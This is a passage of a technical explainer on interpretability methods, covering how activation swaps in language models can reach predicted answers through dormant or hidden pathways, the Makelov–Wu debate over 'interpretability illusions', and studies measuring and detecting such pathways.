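Researchers can report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map, rather than testing only one kind of map. In the 410-million-parameter model, only the more complex maps reached near-perfect accuracy before training, but even a one-layer reversible network did afterward, so the trained model evidently left less for the map to compute.

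Researchers made similar proposals during the 2020 debate about probes. Pimentel and colleagues suggested reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Voita and Titov suggested measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden vectors, so that a probe gets a worse score if it needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule. An equivalent measure for feature maps would penalise the lookup table in the toy network, which needs a separate entry for every pair of inputs, but would penalise the map for the onion representation very little, because one short rule covers every case.

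Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how many points of interchange accuracy justify an extra layer. They note that the debate about probes never settled the question either. They advise researchers to decide case by case. Those with good reason to expect a linear representation should use a linear map, and others may have to examine the trade-off.

A full curve of accuracy against map complexity allows some comparisons without choosing how heavily to penalize complexity. If one hypothesis is more accurate than another at every level of complexity, it is the better description by this standard. If the trained network needs a much simpler map than a random network to reach the same accuracy, training has made the variable easier to use. But when the curves cross, the ranking depends on the penalty.

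### Whether a single algorithm exists to be found

Even with an agreed limit on the map, more than one algorithm might pass the test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine its true value. Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux's group found that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it.

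The second kind of ambiguity may be harmless. In the colour questions, for example, swapping the position works at different tokens in different layers, probably because the model moves the information. If so, there can be more than one right answer about where the model stores the position.

Finding several matching algorithms is a bigger problem if they describe different computations. Sometimes one is only a less detailed version of another, as when one stores the final answer and the other also stores a step before it. But the toy network matched both an algorithm that swaps the carry and one that swaps the tens digit, and these predict different outputs for the same pair of sums. Both could pass because each had its own map. If both had to use the same map and the same swapped coordinate, at most one of the predictions could be right for that pair.

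## Right answers through pathways the model does not normally use

Keeping the feature map linear rules out the lookup table that falsely indicated a carry in the toy network, but a linear swap can still succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a single direction can produce the predicted output by switching on part of a network that ordinary inputs never activate.

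### Two directions that do nothing separately

Suppose a hidden vector has two entries. The first is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every sum, although changing it would affect the later layers. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first causally disconnected and one like the second dormant.

Swapping the first entry has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the second replaces 0 with 0. But a swap along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, does have an effect:

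1. The base has a carry, so its vector is (1, 0). The source has none, so its vector is (−1, 0).
2. The base's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Replacing the first component with the second adds $-\sqrt{2}\,v$, or (−1, −1), to the base vector.
4. The new vector is (0, −1).

The second entry is now −1, a value it never has for an ordinary sum. A swap in the other direction would make it 1. The entry therefore indicates whether the source has a carry, and if the later layers happen to respond to it in the right way, the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

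In general, let $d$ be the disconnected direction and $m$ the dormant one, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. If the base and source have the same component along $m$, the swap gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d^{\top}h_s - d^{\top}h_b)\,(d + m).$$

Of the changes along $d$ and $m$, only the one along $m$ affects the later layers. Its size comes entirely from $d$, so the swap turns information the model doesn't use into a signal it can use.

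Makelov and colleagues also built a complete network with this property. For an input $x$, its hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second entry plus the third, so it simply returns $x$. These are the results of swaps from a source of 5 into a base of 1:

| What is swapped | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
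| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between the first and second entries | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two swaps would both reach 100% interchange accuracy, but only the third entry normally carries the signal. DAS could learn either direction because its loss depends only on the output.

### The evidence from GPT-2 Small

A transformer's MLPs contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Changes to the hidden values within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, called the matrix's null space, therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. The perpendicular directions, which do affect the output, form the matrix's row space.

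Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences like the Mary and John one. They trained DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP for the position of the repeated name. This MLP lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the names, and a successful swap should make the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The researchers measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

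| What is swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP has a large effect, but swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the original answer. Only the order of the names differed, so swapping the whole layer should have changed the answer if the MLP contributed the position.

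As expected from the construction, removing the null-space part of the direction removed most of the effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. Removing the null-space part of the residual-stream direction still left a reduction of 127.5%, so this direction's effect doesn't depend on that part.

Makelov and colleagues argue that similar directions probably exist in any MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem. MIB searches the residual stream in four of its five tasks and the outputs of attention heads in the fifth, so the MLP result doesn't directly discredit MIB's scores.

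### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, object to the word "illusion". They accept that swaps can work this way but regard the directions as discoveries about how the network represents information.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the row-space check would reject a correct explanation. In the three-entry network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line in that direction. The part of the third entry, (0, 0, 1), that lies in the row space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that using this part alone, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore classify the third entry as an illusion, although it carries the network's signal.

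However, this result depends on the length of the vector. The row-space part has a length of about 0.45, but swapping along a direction requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the swap produces the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third entry passes. (Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but in this example the illusion disappears.) The misleading diagonal also passes, because this network's row space has only one direction, so the check can't distinguish the two explanations here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions.

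Their broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Changing the input moves the toy network's hidden vector along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly in the null space. We have no reason to expect natural variation to stay outside the null space, so a direction that represents a variable faithfully may also lie partly in it, and a null-space component alone is not enough to discredit a direction.

Wu and colleagues add that the toy network can be read as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that after a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction plays the role of the faithful one. They argue that this ambiguity is less natural in a real transformer, where the rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

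The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing, because interchange accuracy was 4.2% on a task that the model performs with 91.6% accuracy. They warn that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, the reduction is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

GPT-2 started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the ratio to about 6. The swap rarely changed the answer, but it had a substantial effect, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would change the answer.

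The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and measured its effect on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that DAS gives misleading results when it is trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

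The groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues measured interchange accuracy for the name's position at about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-authored DAS, the reply, and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

The two papers disagree mainly about what a successful swap should establish. Makelov and colleagues assume that an explanation should describe the pathway the model uses on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues dispute this because a pathway that only an intervention reveals is still part of the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues, in turn, dispute that a swap has to change the answer to count as evidence. The ordinary pathway is the one that matters for deciding whether a model computes a carry when it adds.

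### How far interventions move hidden vectors

Activating a dormant direction produces a hidden vector unlike any the model produces by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether interventions commonly produce such vectors and when this matters.

Swapping individual entries between hidden states almost inevitably creates some vectors that the model does not normally produce. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, meaning those without dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem.

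The Earth Mover's Distance measured how far altered vectors departed from natural ones in language models. It is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud of vectors would have to move to match the other cloud. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural vectors.

The experiments tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing vectors with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. The first two used Llama 3 8B, and the third used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. For all three methods, the distance measured for the altered vectors exceeded the baseline. Because the measure compares whole sets of vectors, it doesn't give the share of individual interventions that push a vector outside the natural range.

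Many departures from naturally occurring hidden states are harmless, such as a change in the null space of the next weight matrix. If later layers respond only to the sign of a value, a swap that changes it from 5 to 1 also leaves the model's output the same, even if the 1 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the vector.

Other departures from natural vectors occur because a swap has successfully isolated a variable. For example, a swap might change the country of Paris to Japan but leave its language as French. A departure from natural vectors is therefore not enough reason to reject a swap.

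It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in the relevant context. Grant and colleagues give an example with four entries in the hidden vector and three units in the next layer. The units compute the following sums and output zero if the result is negative:

$$0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5, \qquad h_2 - 0.5, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4.$$

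The network outputs A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each class has two natural examples. The intervention adds the average A vector minus the average B vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B example.

| Example | Hidden vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
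| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions produce the expected answer, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural example activates. One possible safeguard is to move each altered vector to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors. Both altered vectors move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). An average of natural vectors doesn't necessarily behave like a natural vector, and this one activates no unit, so the network answers B. The safeguard removes the first intervention's false success, but also the second's success, which relied only on a unit that the network normally uses.

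A hidden pathway can also have effects that the original tests don't reveal. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, which the network normally gives only when a separate context value exceeds 1. After the intervention on the first B example, the network gives C once that value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only values up to 0.75 would see the expected answer A every time.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural vectors

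Grant and colleagues tried to reduce these departures by adding a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they find natural inputs that already have the combination of variable values that the swap should create. They average the hidden vectors of those inputs to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the altered vector $\hat{h}$ for differing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\hat{h}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

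The first term measures distance, and the second rewards vectors that point in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered vectors closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

A second version applies the penalty only within the subspaces assigned to the variables. The researchers tested it on a small network that sorted artificial vectors into ten classes. Training with this penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods had an accuracy above 99%. The subspaces found with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training set.

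The penalty treats harmful and harmless departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty also requires natural inputs with the desired combination of values, which may not exist if one variable determines another.

### Pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway, so researchers can't check whether a detector works. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen avoided this problem by planting pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters.

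The models performed two tasks: subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along one direction and activates only when that measurement exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value was 4.0, the threshold might be 4.2. An intervention that raises the value to 5 would then activate the unit, which can push the model towards an answer. No unit activates on the benchmark prompts, so the model's decisions on them are unchanged.

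The researchers planted 24 units at a time and varied how they influenced the model:

| Type of pathway | How it influences the model |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units write directly towards an answer or another token |
| Hijack | The units drive one existing neuron |
| Distributed | The units drive 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | The units drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range |

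The first three types are visible in individual units, because at least one unit can take a value outside its natural range. In the in-range type, every unit stays within its natural range and only the combination of values is unusual.

Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions. These included whole-vector swaps, DAS swaps and average differences scaled by up to five times. For each intervention in a model with planted pathways, they compared the margin between the two answers with the pathways on and off. The following invented margins show how the labels work, with positive values favouring the predicted answer:

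| Margin with pathways on | Margin with pathways off | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | Success without much help from the pathways |
| 2 | 0.8 | Pathway-dominated success |
| 2 | −1 | Pathway-dominated and wrong-mechanism success |

A success is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of its margin. It is a wrong-mechanism success only if turning the pathways off changes the answer. Because the researchers control the pathways, these labels are exact and can serve as a standard for judging detectors.

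### Detecting a wrong mechanism

A detector gives each successful intervention a suspicion score. Liu and Chen evaluated the scores using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give genuine successes higher scores than wrong-mechanism ones.

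Two detectors measured how unusual the altered vector was at the site of the swap, but both distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones poorly. One used the distance to the nearest natural vector, and the other used local principal component analysis (PCA), which measures the distance to a flat approximation of the nearby natural vectors. Neither exceeded an AUROC of 0.62 on any combination of model, task and pathway. On the pronoun task, both ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones.

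Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes could alter the decision through the planted pathways, while genuine successes often required larger changes. If so, the poor scores partly reflect how easy these pathways were to activate. But the scores also show that a swap can stay close to natural vectors and still succeed through the wrong mechanism.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the later layers:

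1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer, excluding the most extreme 0.2% of values.
2. Make the swap and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the swap, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

If $m$ is the margin in favour of the chosen answer and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin after clamping, the score is

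$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{median size of the natural margin}}.$$

For example, if the median is 4 and clamping reduces a margin of 4 to −1, the score is 1.25. A departure that later layers do not use scores 0, however unusual the vector is at the site.

HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the three visible types of pathway in all four models. But clamping is designed to detect neurons outside their natural range, and Liu and Chen describe these cases as sanity checks. For the silent type, they define the labels by switching off the planted units, which is almost the same as clamping those units to zero.

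In-range pathways are the more informative test, and on these the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was 0.94 for agreement but only 0.54 for pronouns. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural combinations before clamping raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. This didn't reliably help with pronouns in GPT-2 or Qwen, where the AUROC was 0.57 and 0.48 respectively.

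### DAS and the planted shortcuts

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. These are the shares of its successes that were pathway-dominated:

| Model | Pronouns, visible pathways | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, visible pathways | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
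| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on the visible pathways in every model. With silent units in GPT-2, it produced the predicted answer 91% of the time, and about 90% of those successes were pathway-dominated. A researcher who saw only the interchange accuracy would conclude that DAS had found the model's representation of gender.

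The planted pathways had large effects. For the visible types, exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation shifted the margin by about 3. The results show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often training creates one. The much lower share for agreement in GPT-2 suggests that DAS can avoid a shortcut when the model's own signal is strong, although this held less well in the larger models.

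A penalty on unusual activity in later layers, where the pathways act, reduced the problem in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, it lowered the pathway-dominated share for visible pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, but the success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues' penalty does not apply to these later layers.

The penalty worked much less well when the researchers prevented DAS from using the main directions in the hidden vector, including the one DAS had found in the unmodified model. This restricted search tests whether DAS can succeed without the genuine signal. Even with the penalty, 92–100% of DAS's remaining successes on pronouns with visible pathways were pathway-dominated.

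### The check on unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied HPC to the four models without planting anything, to look for hidden pathways that training may have created. They treated a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. They added indirect object identification for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. Restricted DAS gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. When the researchers excluded only the largest principal component and the original DAS direction, none of the search's 2,232 successes was suspect. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

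Qwen was the exception. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successes (about 32%) from the same restricted search were suspect. Excluding four components instead of one gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, respectively. All of these cases occurred at the last token in layer 20. The agreement search succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so the suspect cases made up about 2% of all attempts.

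Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they have no exact label for them. Clamping can overestimate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. The neurons involved are normally active but had moved outside their usual range.

Despite the low rates elsewhere, an unmodified model could rely on unusual combinations of neurons in many successful swaps without the check detecting it. When the researchers applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones.

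The check also clamped only MLP neurons at the last token, so it didn't cover pathways through attention or at other positions. In the two largest models, it examined only every second one of the later MLP layers. All the interventions were in the residual stream, so they didn't test Makelov and colleagues' claim that misleading directions are common inside MLPs.

These findings come from a single preprint, and some of the detector scores were unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations, but those configurations share prompts and aren't independent replications.
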